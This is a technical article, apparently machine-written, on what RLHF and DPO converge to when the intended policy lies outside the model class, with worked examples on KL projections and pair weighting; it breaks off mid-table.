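# What preference fine-tuning converges to when the intended policy lies outside the model class

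## How preference fine-tuning works and what it assumes

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a trained language model using comparisons between responses. People, or another model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of response they picked. Two methods dominate the literature. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its usual two-stage form, first fits a scoring function to the comparisons and then trains the model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the model to the comparisons in one supervised step. The derivations of both methods identify a policy that training should reach and assume that some setting of the model's parameters produces it. If none does, training can still converge, but to a different policy that depends on the method and on the comparisons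 the developers collected.

A policy, written π(y|x), is a probability distribution over responses y given a prompt x. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally a model that has already learned to imitate good demonstrations. The data are triples of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the textbook pipeline, in which the reference policy generates both responses and human labellers choose between them. Developers often reuse public comparisons of responses from some other model instead. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 dialogues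 from such a dataset and had to build a reference policy afterwards by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison records which response won and nothing about the margin. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the link. Each response has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

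p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A reward gap of 0 gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about annotators that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and always picks the response that looks better to them. Across annotators, the difference between their biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 27% who pick the response with the lower reward have not made a mistake, and how often annotators pick it shows the size of the reward gap. Some disagreement is normal, as Rafailov and colleagues found in a human study of summaries. People agreed with each other on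 87% of judgments when one system was plainly worse (it won 17% of the time), but on only 65% when the two systems were close.

Two-stage RLHF begins by choosing the parameters φ of a neural network r_φ, the reward model, to minimise

−E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))],

the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices. Only differences in reward enter. Adding any function of the prompt alone to r_φ therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged too.

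The reward model has to share information between responses. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, plenty to estimate a separate score for each model. A typical preference dataset has N prompt-response pairs but only about N/2 comparisons, since each pair is compared once, and estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models therefore predict the score from features of the text, which already limits the reward functions they can produce.

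### The KL-penalised objective and its solution

The second stage trains the policy to earn high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

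The solution takes a few lines of algebra. For one prompt, the objective is Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which gives

−β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is positive but does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into a proper distribution,

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

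and the objective becomes −β KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β log Z. The second term does not depend on π. Maximising the objective therefore means minimising KL(π ‖ π⋆), and the minimum is zero, at π = π⋆.

Everything up to the last clause holds for any set of policies, but the last clause requires the set to contain π⋆. Rafailov and colleagues state this condition in their appendix by maximising over "a general non-parametric policy class", which contains every distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call the same assumption tabular, meaning that the policy has a free entry for every prompt and response. Over a smaller class that excludes π⋆, the objective still ranks policies by their divergence from π⋆, but no policy in the class has zero divergence.

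A small case with one prompt and three responses shows what the formula does.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| π⋆ at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| π⋆ at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| π⋆ at β = 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

### How DPO follows from it

DPO runs the closed form backwards. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The sum Z(x) ranges over all possible responses and nobody can compute it for a language model, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes a difference of two rewards. What remains expresses the annotators' choices through π⋆ and π_ref alone. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy π_θ where π⋆ stood and maximise the likelihood, which yields the DPO loss:

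−E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

This is the reward-model loss again, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of r_φ. That quantity is the implicit reward.

Replacing π⋆ with π_θ is the step that requires an unrestricted policy class. Rafailov and colleagues prove that their change of variables loses no generality, in that every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model differs from the implicit reward of some policy only by a function of the prompt. But the theorem allows any distribution as a policy, so the policy it supplies may be one that no θ can produce.

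### The intended policy

The *intended policy* is π⋆ computed from the true reward. It maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty when nothing limits what the model can represent. This definition is narrower than "what developers want". For example, at β = 5 in the table, the intended policy gives most probability to A, the response annotators like least, because the reference policy favours A and the KL penalty is large.

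*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the intended policy π⋆ ranks a preferred response y_w above a rejected one y_l only if log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) exceeds −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β. For C against A, the left side is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so π⋆ ranks them in the wrong order for any β above about 2.2. With Bradley-Terry preferences and an unrestricted model class, DPO and two-stage RLHF both have their optimum at π⋆, so the paper's claim that they pursue different objectives in such cases cannot be right about where the methods end up. The wrong order is a property of π⋆ itself, and a method that reproduces it has optimized its objective correctly. The definition of π⋆ also doesn't guarantee that the reward measures anything beyond which responses this group of annotators picks.

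### Realizability of preferences, rewards and policies

A target is realizable if it lies inside the model class and misspecified otherwise. Preference fine-tuning has three targets, and each can be misspecified on its own.

*Preference probabilities* are realizable when some reward function, however complicated, reproduces them through the Bradley-Terry formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this holds exactly when the odds of y beating y′ factor into a ratio h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. For example, if people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 for each pair, so the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, or about 84%. If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, no reward function fits, even though the preferences contain no cycle. Pukdee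 and colleagues also show that developers can guarantee realizability by drawing the winning and losing responses independently of each other, for example from a "good" and a "bad" generator. The fitted reward is then the log ratio of the two generators' probabilities, which may not be a reward developers care about.

*Reward functions* are realizable when some φ makes r_φ equal to the true reward, up to a function of the prompt. *Policies* are realizable when some θ gives π_θ = π⋆. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) treat these as independent conditions for two-stage RLHF, because the reward model and the policy are different networks. They cite OpenAI's InstructGPT work, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. DPO has only one network, and its implicit reward matches the true reward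 if and only if π_θ = π⋆, so when the policy class is too small to contain the intended policy, DPO cannot represent the true reward either.

A simple reward does not always imply a policy that is simple to represent. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) points out that π⋆ is an energy-based model, a distribution defined by a score for each whole response and then normalised. A language model has to produce the same distribution one token at a time. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove that for some distributions the whole-string score is easy to compute, but a token-by-token model can match the next-token probabilities only if its number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The proof assumes NP ⊄ P/poly, a standard conjecture in complexity theory.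 For example, a reward model can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle in one pass, but a policy that writes only valid solutions must determine, before writing a first token, whether any solution begins that way, which amounts to solving the puzzle.

The theorem concerns worst cases as length grows, so ordinary preferences about tone or accuracy may well be easy. Lin and colleagues also find that the limitation can be avoided with latent-variable models, which generate intermediate text that does not count as part of the answer. Models that reason at length before responding look quite similar to these.

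### Why a language model cannot represent every policy

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which is small by current standards, each prompt has about 8 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token responses. A model with 70 billion parameters has only 7 × 10¹⁰ to cover all prompts and response lengths. Gopalan and colleagues base their argument on this disparity, which establishes that almost every conceivable policy lies outside the model class. It is less certain that the intended policy does, since some preferences, such as one for shorter answers, have a compact description.

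The output layer adds a more specific limit. A transformer computes its next-token scores (logits) by multiplying an internal vector of dimension D by a fixed matrix, so a table of logits for many contexts has rank at most D. D is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) states the usual conclusion that this "softmax bottleneck" restricts the conditional distributions a model can realize. The restriction probably matters less than the gap between D and the vocabulary size implies. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision, for any vocabulary. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares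 trained models with the next-token frequencies in their training text. A table of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model in the comparison, approximates those frequencies well. The trained transformer approximates them less well, so its errors must come largely from something other than the rank limit.

Developers often narrow the model class further to save memory, either by freezing the lower layers or by using low-rank adapters. Freezing the lower layers fixes the representation they pass to the layers above. If two responses that call for different treatment have nearly the same representation, the trainable layers have little information to separate them. Low-rank adapters keep each original weight matrix and add the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and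 the change to the matrix has rank 8 at most. Both methods keep the reference policy in the class, since leaving the trainable part unchanged recovers it, but they restrict the directions in which training can move away from it. How much this restriction worsens the result in practice is an empirical question.

### Errors that are not misspecification

A fine-tuned model can miss the intended policy for other reasons, and the results may look the same from outside. If the trainable parameters in the table's three-response example can only raise or lower the probabilities of B and C together, in the reference policy's ratio of 3 to 2, then the implicit rewards of B and C are always equal. DPO therefore predicts that annotators split evenly between the two, but 73% choose C, so the prediction is off by 23 percentage points.

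The error from having too little data shrinks as more comparisons are collected. The observed share has a standard error of about 4.4 points with 100 comparisons of B with C and about 0.44 with 10,000, while the 23 points do not change. Yang and colleagues use separate terms for the gap between the target and the best policy in the class, for sampling error, which falls as 1/√N, and for imperfect optimisation. Scarce data can also make methods differ in accuracy when nothing is misspecified. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward uses only k of d features. After n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, whereas the error of a reward model that exploits the sparsity is roughly (k log d)/n.

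Failed optimisation is harder to recognise. Godey and Artzi invented a trivial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen token, and proved that a transformer can represent it almost perfectly. They then trained a transformer with 106 million non-embedding parameters on 41 million tokens of this language. It learned the pattern when the vocabulary was small. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, no learning rate they tried led to proper convergence, although each token appeared about 300 times in the data. They attribute the failure to the output layer, which in the pretrained models they measured discards 95–99% of the norm of the training signal during backpropagation. A large remaining loss is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the target lies outside the class.

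The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for honest disagreement, but not for mislabelled pairs, which record a choice the annotator did not make because of a slip or a misread response. If 10% of labels flip at random, the recorded share preferring C over B tends to 68% instead of 73%, and the estimated reward gap tends to 0.78 instead of 1. More data of the same quality would not correct this, but clean labels would. Flips can also cause misspecification. The gap between A and C is truly 2, but the noisy labels give 1.42, whereas two steps of 0.78 require 1.55, so no reward function fits the noisy preferences exactly.

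The 23-point error in the restricted model remains even with unlimited clean data and exact optimisation, which is the working test for misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues analyse DPO under these conditions, with the full Bradley-Terry probabilities as input and an optimiser that finds the minimum. Statisticians call the parameter value a method reaches in this setting pseudo-true.

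## What a misspecified model converges to

Suppose N observations come independently from a distribution p, and an analyst fits a model q_θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the θ that gives the data the highest average log-probability. As N grows, the average for any fixed θ approaches its expected value, which has two parts:

E_p[log q_θ(z)] = E_p[log p(z)] − KL(p‖q_θ).

Only the KL term depends on θ, so with unlimited data maximum likelihood minimises KL(p‖q_θ), whether or not some θ reproduces p. If one does, the minimiser is the true parameter. Otherwise, the minimiser is called the pseudo-true parameter, and its distribution is the forward KL projection of p onto the model class.

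Robert Berk and Peter Huber reached this result independently in the 1960s. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) covered the Bayesian case, in which data update a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior. Huber gave general conditions for maximum likelihood in 1967. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White unified the theory, stressed the KL interpretation, and warned that the limit may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. White also showed that the usual tests fail under misspecification, a problem that the sandwich covariance addresses.

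A misspecified model sometimes still converges to the value the analyst wanted. Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, consider a model in which θ is the centre of a symmetric curve. If the true distribution is also symmetric and the logarithm of the model's density is strictly concave in θ, the best-fitting centre is the true centre, no matter how wrong the curve's shape is. This can fail without concavity: Persi Diaconis and David Freedman fitted a heavy-tailed Cauchy curve to a symmetric distribution with two peaks and found two best-fitting centres, neither of which was the true centre.

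### Conditions, and what happens with several best fits

The average log-likelihood has to approach its expected value at all θ together. If it only converged at each θ separately, the maximiser could keep landing on values of θ where the average is not yet close to its expected value. Standard conditions for this joint convergence are that the log-likelihood is continuous in θ and that its absolute value has a bound with a finite expectation. A best θ must also exist, and with preference data it may not. If annotators choose A over B every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted reward gap grows, so no finite gap maximises it.

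The remaining condition is uniqueness, meaning that only one value of θ minimizes the divergence. Bunke and Milhaud work through a case that violates it. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 0, and the model is a normal distribution with mean θ and variance a + bθ². If the true variance is 3 and a = b = 1, the model has the right mean at θ = 0, but its variance is 1. Moving θ away from 0 makes the mean wrong but at first brings the variance closer to 3. The divergence is smallest at θ = 1 and θ = −1, where the model's variance is 2 and the divergence is 0.30, compared with 0.45 at θ = 0.

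As the sample grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate gets closer to the pair of best-fitting values, θ = 1 and θ = −1. The sample determines which one it is near, and in large samples each has probability one half. The posterior mean can do worse. At any given large sample size, it is probably near 1 or −1 too, but as data keep arriving without end, it repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to every value in between, including θ = 0, the worst fit in the interval. Berk had already shown by example that the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over the best-fitting parameters.

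A neural network always has many best parameter settings, since swapping two hidden units changes θ without changing the function. These ties are harmless, but ties between settings that produce different policies matter, because exact optimisation on two large samples could then yield two different models.

### What the best fit reproduces

At a minimum in the interior of the parameter space the derivative of the divergence is zero, so the pseudo-true parameter satisfies

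E_p[∇_θ log q_θ(z)] = 0.

The condition is easiest to interpret in an exponential family, a class of the form q_θ(y) = h(y) exp(θ·t(y) − a(θ)). Here t(y) is a list of features of y, h is a fixed baseline, and a(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of log q_θ(y) is t(y) − ∇a(θ), and ∇a(θ) equals the model's own average of t. The condition becomes

E_p[t(y)] = E_{q_θ}[t(y)].

The best fit reproduces the true averages of the model's features. A normal distribution has the features y and y², so its best fit to any data has the right mean and variance. If the data have two peaks with a gap between them, the fitted curve has its single peak at the mean, which may be in the gap. Bunke and Milhaud note that the best fit is unique, and Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found exponential models well behaved under misspecification given mild assumptions.

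Policies can have this form too. With π_ref as the baseline, the class π_θ ∝ π_ref exp(θ·t) contains the intended policy whenever the true reward is a weighted sum of the features t. Suppose the only features are the length of a response and whether it is a refusal. The forward projection then has the same average length and refusal rate as the intended policy. But two refusals of the same length keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, even if the intended policy strongly favours one of them.

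When the same θ is used for many prompts, the averages are also taken over prompts. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, an intended policy that refuses 90% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has an overall refusal rate of 45%. A policy that refuses 85% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has the same overall rate, so it also satisfies the condition for the refusal feature.

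For a general neural network, the gradient ∇_θ log q_θ replaces the features. Its average under the model's own distribution is always zero, so the first-order condition still equates its averages under the true distribution and the fitted model. This condition is a weaker description of the fit than in an exponential family, because these features change with θ and local minima and saddle points also satisfy it.

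### Why the limit depends on the inputs

Regression models and preference models describe an outcome given an input x, and maximum likelihood minimises the divergence averaged over inputs, E_x[KL(p(·|x)‖q_θ(·|x))]. If one θ makes the divergence zero at every input, it minimises this average however often each input occurs. Otherwise, the minimiser trades off fit across inputs, with more weight on those that occur more often.

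*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) states that the fitted slopes in least-squares regression depend on the distribution of inputs if and only if the true average outcome is a nonlinear function of the inputs. For example, if the outcome equals x² with no noise, a straight line has slope 1 when fitted to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Two research teams with unlimited data could report these different slopes for the same relationship without either making a calculation error. The paper suggests that this explains some of the disagreement meta-analyses find between studies.

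They also point out that a wrong model looks more accurate over a narrow range. A line fitted to x² between 0 and 1 misses it by up to 0.17, but a line fitted over an interval of width 0.1 misses it by at most about 0.002. A model can therefore pass every check on the available inputs and still fail on a wider range.

In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) turn the observation into a definition that covers almost any kind of regression. They call a fitted quantity well-specified if its limit is the same for every input distribution that can identify it. For an estimator that solves a first-order condition, they prove that this holds exactly when a single θ satisfies the condition at every input, not just on average.

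The restricted model in the previous section's three-response example fails this test. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, but the model must give B and C the same reward. Let g be that shared reward minus the reward of A. When A is compared with B, 73% of annotators choose B, which corresponds to g = 1. When A is compared with C, 88% choose C, which corresponds to g = 2. The first-order condition sets σ(g) to the average of the two percentages, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

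| Share of A–B among comparisons involving A | Limit of g |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.42 |
| 10% | 1.86 |

DPO, whose inputs are prompts with pairs of responses, inherits this dependence on how often each pair occurs.

Comparisons of B with C have no effect on g, because the model predicts an even split between them whatever the value of g. A developer who collected only A–B and B–C comparisons would find g = 1 whatever their proportions, while the prediction for B against C stayed 23 percentage points off. If a fitted parameter stays the same when the data are reweighted, it is not a compromise between the inputs in the data, but the model may still have errors that no parameter affects.

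Buja and colleagues use reweighting as a diagnostic, which they say can detect misspecification but not rule it out. They refit a regression several times, each time giving more weight to observations near a different value of one input, and plot how the coefficient changes. In data on homelessness in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, the ordinary coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.17, which looks like no association. In the reweighted fits, the association appeared negative in tracts with few minority residents and positive in tracts with many.

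### Forward and reverse projection

Maximum likelihood chooses the policy q that minimises KL(target‖q), while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖target). Both methods recover the target if the model class contains it, but their solutions can be very different if it doesn't.

Suppose a response contains two words that are spelled differently in British and American English. The target policy uses British spelling for both words 48% of the time, American for both 48% of the time, and one of each 4% of the time. Each policy in the model class spells the two words independently, using the American spelling with probability s. It therefore produces two British spellings with probability (1−s)², one of each with probability 2s(1−s), and two American spellings with probability s², which is a binomial distribution. No value of s makes both consistent responses common and the mixed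 one rare.

The binomial family is an exponential family whose feature is the number of American spellings. The forward projection matches the model's average, 2s, to the target's average, 1, so s = 0.5. For the reverse projection, setting the derivative of KL(q‖target) to zero gives log((1−s)/s) = (1−2s) log 24, which has solutions near 0.056, 0.5 and 0.944. The divergence has a local maximum at 0.5 and equal minima at the other two.

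| | Both British | Mixed | Both American | KL(target‖q) | KL(q‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward projection, s = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Reverse projection, s = 0.056 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 2.08 | 0.64 |

The forward projection mixes American and British spelling half the time, although the target almost never does. The reverse projection is mostly consistent but almost never uses American spelling. Its mirror image, which almost never uses British spelling, fits equally well, so this is also a case where two different policies are both best fits.

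The weights in each formula explain the difference. Forward KL weights each log ratio by the target's probability. As s approaches 0, the term for two American spellings, 0.48 log(0.48/s²), grows without limit, so minimizing forward KL spreads probability across both consistent responses. The excess probability on the mixed response raises the divergence only by leaving less for the two consistent responses, since the mixed response's own term is negative, 0.04 log(0.04/0.50), or −0.10. Reverse KL weights each log ratio by the model's probability, so a response the model almost never gives contributes almost nothing, however common it is in the target.

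These behaviours are usually called mode-covering and mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of the distribution. Reverse KL gives a finite penalty to a policy that collapses onto one mode. For example, using British spelling every time has a reverse KL of −log 0.48 = 0.73, against 0.64 for the best member of the class, whereas its forward KL would be infinite. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for image generators, therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that a policy can collapse onto one mode without penalty under reverse KL.

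*TMPO* also argues for forward KL using Pinsker's inequality, which implies that no outcome's probability is off by more than √(KL/2). The bound is useful when the divergence is close to zero, which a misspecified class prevents. In the spelling example, the bound allows an error of 0.51, and the forward projection's actual error on the mixed response is 0.46. The inequality also holds for reverse KL, so it gives no reason to prefer either direction.

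How much of this applies to large models depends on how restricted they are. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that highly expressive models may weaken both tendencies, though the choice of KL direction can still affect performance. A lost mode is also weak evidence of misspecification. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) shows that reverse KL can shift probability onto a subset of the target's likely categories within a few gradient steps, even when the model can represent the whole target.

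The result also depends on the starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, illustrates this with a policy that has one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. In the illustration, supervised fine-tuning stretches the policy toward the new target and pulls probability away from the old peak, although its forward KL objective might be expected to preserve that peak. Reinforcement learning moves the new peak and leaves the old one alone. The illustration shows a mechanism and doesn't prove a theorem, but it is a good reason not to predict forgetting from the direction of the KL alone.

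### The nearest policy and the policy with the highest reward

The spelling target is the intended policy for a simple preference problem in which the reference policy chooses each spelling by a fair coin flip, β = 1, and the reward is log 24 (about 3.18) for consistent responses and 0 for mixed ones. The closed form for π⋆ then gives exactly (0.48, 0.04, 0.48).

The forward projection, s = 0.5, is the reference policy itself, so fitting this class to unlimited samples from the intended policy would leave the average reward at 1.59. The reverse projection has an average reward of 2.84. The highest in the class is 3.18, from a policy that always uses one spelling. After subtracting the KL penalty, that policy scores 1.79, the reverse projection 1.89 and the reference policy 1.59. The reverse projection must have the highest penalised reward in the class, because maximising penalised reward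 over a class is the same as minimising KL(π‖π⋆). Minimising forward KL gives no guarantee about reward, with or without the penalty.

Agnostic learning theory studies when a learner can find the best-scoring member of a class without assuming that the class contains the optimum. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) summarises the theory for classification, which is close to complete. Whatever distribution the data come from, the learner must return, with high probability, a predictor whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in the class. A learner can do this if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Picking the predictor with the fewest errors on the sample uses close to the minimum amount of data. This guarantee does not transfer to maximum likelihood, because maximum likelihood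 minimises a divergence instead of directly minimising the score of interest.

The guarantee covers data but not computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point to natural classification problems that are easy when the model class contains the truth but computationally intractable when it does not.

Reinforcement learning is harder still. Li measures a policy class by its spanning capacity, roughly the number of distinct situation-action pairs its policies can reach in a deterministic environment. If the learner can restart from chosen situations, spanning capacity determines how much data it needs in the worst case. If it can only play episodes from the beginning, even a small spanning capacity doesn't guarantee that it can learn efficiently. Text generation allows restarts, since the situation is just the text so far. But if each possible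 ten-token response can be produced by some policy in the class, the capacity is at least 8 × 10⁴⁶, the number of responses counted earlier. In the worst case, the reward singles out one of these responses, and no method can do much better than trying them until it finds the right one. Human preferences have far more structure, so the bound is a poor guide to typical difficulty, but it does rule out a useful guarantee that depends on the policy class alone.

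Guarantees therefore need further assumptions. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) assumes that the policy class is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members, and that it satisfies variational gradient dominance. Roughly, this second condition means that any policy much worse than the best in the class can be improved, to first order, by moving toward another policy in the class. Under these assumptions, the paper bounds how much data several algorithms need to get close to the best policy in the class, up to an error that depends on how well the dominance condition holds. Older analyses assumed completeness, which implies that the class contains an optimal policy.

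The spelling class violates both assumptions. At s = 0.5 the gradient of the penalised reward is zero although better policies exist, so exact gradient ascent from the reference policy would never move. Averages of policies in the class can also fall outside it. Choosing between s = 0.056 and s = 0.944 by coin flip before each response gives probabilities of about (0.45, 0.11, 0.45) and cuts the reverse KL from 0.64 to 0.04. Neural network policy classes generally don't contain such averages either. One algorithm that Sherman and colleagues analyse, conservative policy iteration, does not need a convex class, but developers would have to keep a separate network in memory for every iteration.

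All of these results assume that the learner observes the reward it is meant to maximise. If it used a reward model instead, even a perfect agnostic learner would find only the best policy for the fitted reward.

Kosoy and Pathak prove a different kind of guarantee for bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's outcome. Each hypothesis specifies the environment only partly, and an adversary may fill in the rest. The learner's result is compared with the best worst-case result available to someone who knows the true partial specification. For a linear version of the problem, they prove that a polynomial-time learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T. The class must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can be incomplete. Several small generalisations of the linear case are NP-hard.

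## Direct preference optimization as a projection weighted by the data

The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices, so the results on misspecified maximum likelihood apply to it. The model class is the set of all implicit rewards β log(π_θ/π_ref) that some θ produces. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data DPO projects the true reward onto this set, and that the pair weights determine which member is nearest.

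### The theorem and its proof

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with true reward r. For a prompt x and responses y and y′, let w be the pair weight, the share of all comparisons that involve this prompt and this pair. Let p = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) be the true probability that y wins, and let q_θ be the probability that the implicit reward predicts. As the data grow, the average DPO loss approaches

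L(θ) = −Σ w [p log q_θ + (1 − p) log(1 − q_θ)],

where the sum runs over prompts and pairs. Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) inside the brackets splits the loss in two:

L(θ) = Σ w KL(p‖q_θ) + Σ w H(p).

Here KL(p‖q_θ) is the divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities p and q_θ, respectively, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the true choice. The entropy term does not depend on θ, so minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to minimising Σ w KL(p‖q_θ), as the theorem states.

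Gopalan and colleagues call this a reverse KL projection. By the convention used here it is a forward projection, as for any maximum-likelihood method, because the true distribution comes first in the divergence. DPO compares two-outcome preference distributions, one for each pair of responses, and weights the pairs. It therefore differs from the forward projection of the intended policy π⋆ onto the policy class, which would compare two distributions over responses without pair weights.

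The weights matter only when no θ reproduces the true reward, in which case they determine how errors on different pairs trade off. When q_θ is close to p, the divergence is roughly ½ p(1 − p) times the squared error in the reward gap. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for two equally good responses, 0.105 for a reward gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. Before the pair weights are applied, an error on a near tie therefore adds about fourteen times as much to the divergence as an error of the same size on a pair with a gap of 4.

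The weights depend on how developers collect the data. If the reference policy generates both responses, a response it gives 1% of the time appears in about 2% of the comparisons for that prompt. In a public dataset, the weights depend on the models and filters its makers used.

### The implicit rewards near the reference policy

The set of implicit rewards is a curved surface with at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters, inside a space with one dimension for every prompt and response. Gopalan and colleagues replace it with the flat surface that touches it at the reference policy. If θ₀ is the parameter setting of the reference policy, this amounts to

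β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ≈ β ∇log π_ref(y|x) · (θ − θ₀),

with the gradient taken with respect to the parameters at θ₀. The functions on the right fill the same flat surface whatever the value of β, since a larger β only means that a smaller change in θ produces the same function.

The approximation needs a large β because the implicit rewards have to match reward gaps of a fixed size. To create a gap of 1, training must change the log ratio of two probabilities by 1/β. At β = 10, this changes their odds by about 10%. At β = 0.1, a common setting in practice, it changes them by a factor of about 22,000, and a straight-line approximation is unlikely to hold that far from θ₀. If the parameters move by an amount of order 1/β, the neglected second-order term is of order β × (1/β)² = 1/β, so doubling β halves the error.

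The published proof has a gap here. It uses an upper bound on how fast the implicit reward can grow to show that the parameters move by only about 1/β, but this step requires a lower bound. The result therefore requires an extra condition, that a change in the parameters produces a proportionate change in the policy, at least in directions that affect the policy.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same approximation to reduce DPO to logistic regression. Each comparison has a fixed list of features, obtained by subtracting the gradient for the rejected response from the gradient for the preferred one. The regression has no intercept because training starts at the reference policy. Because logistic regression has a convex loss, the approximate problem has two properties that the original problem is not guaranteed to have: it has no bad local minima, and any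 two best fits predict the same preferences on the compared pairs.

### Preference reversal with clean data

Gopalan and colleagues show how much the weights can matter using an example with one prompt, three responses and one parameter. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the policy class is π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^−θ, 1).

For example, response 1 might use British spelling, response 2 American spelling, and response 3 a mixture. Annotators like American spelling best and the mixture least. Raising θ makes British spelling more likely and American spelling less likely, and the implicit reward of the mixture always lies halfway between the other two. The class does not contain the intended policy, because the mixture's true reward is 0 rather than the halfway value of 1.5.

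The normalising constant of π_θ cancels when one implicit reward is subtracted from another. With t = βθ, the implicit reward gaps for pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are exactly 2t, t and −t, so this example needs neither the flat approximation nor a large β. Write x for the coefficient of t and d for the true reward gap. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Σ w x (σ(d) − σ(xt)) = 0.

| Pair | x | True gap d | t that fits this pair alone |
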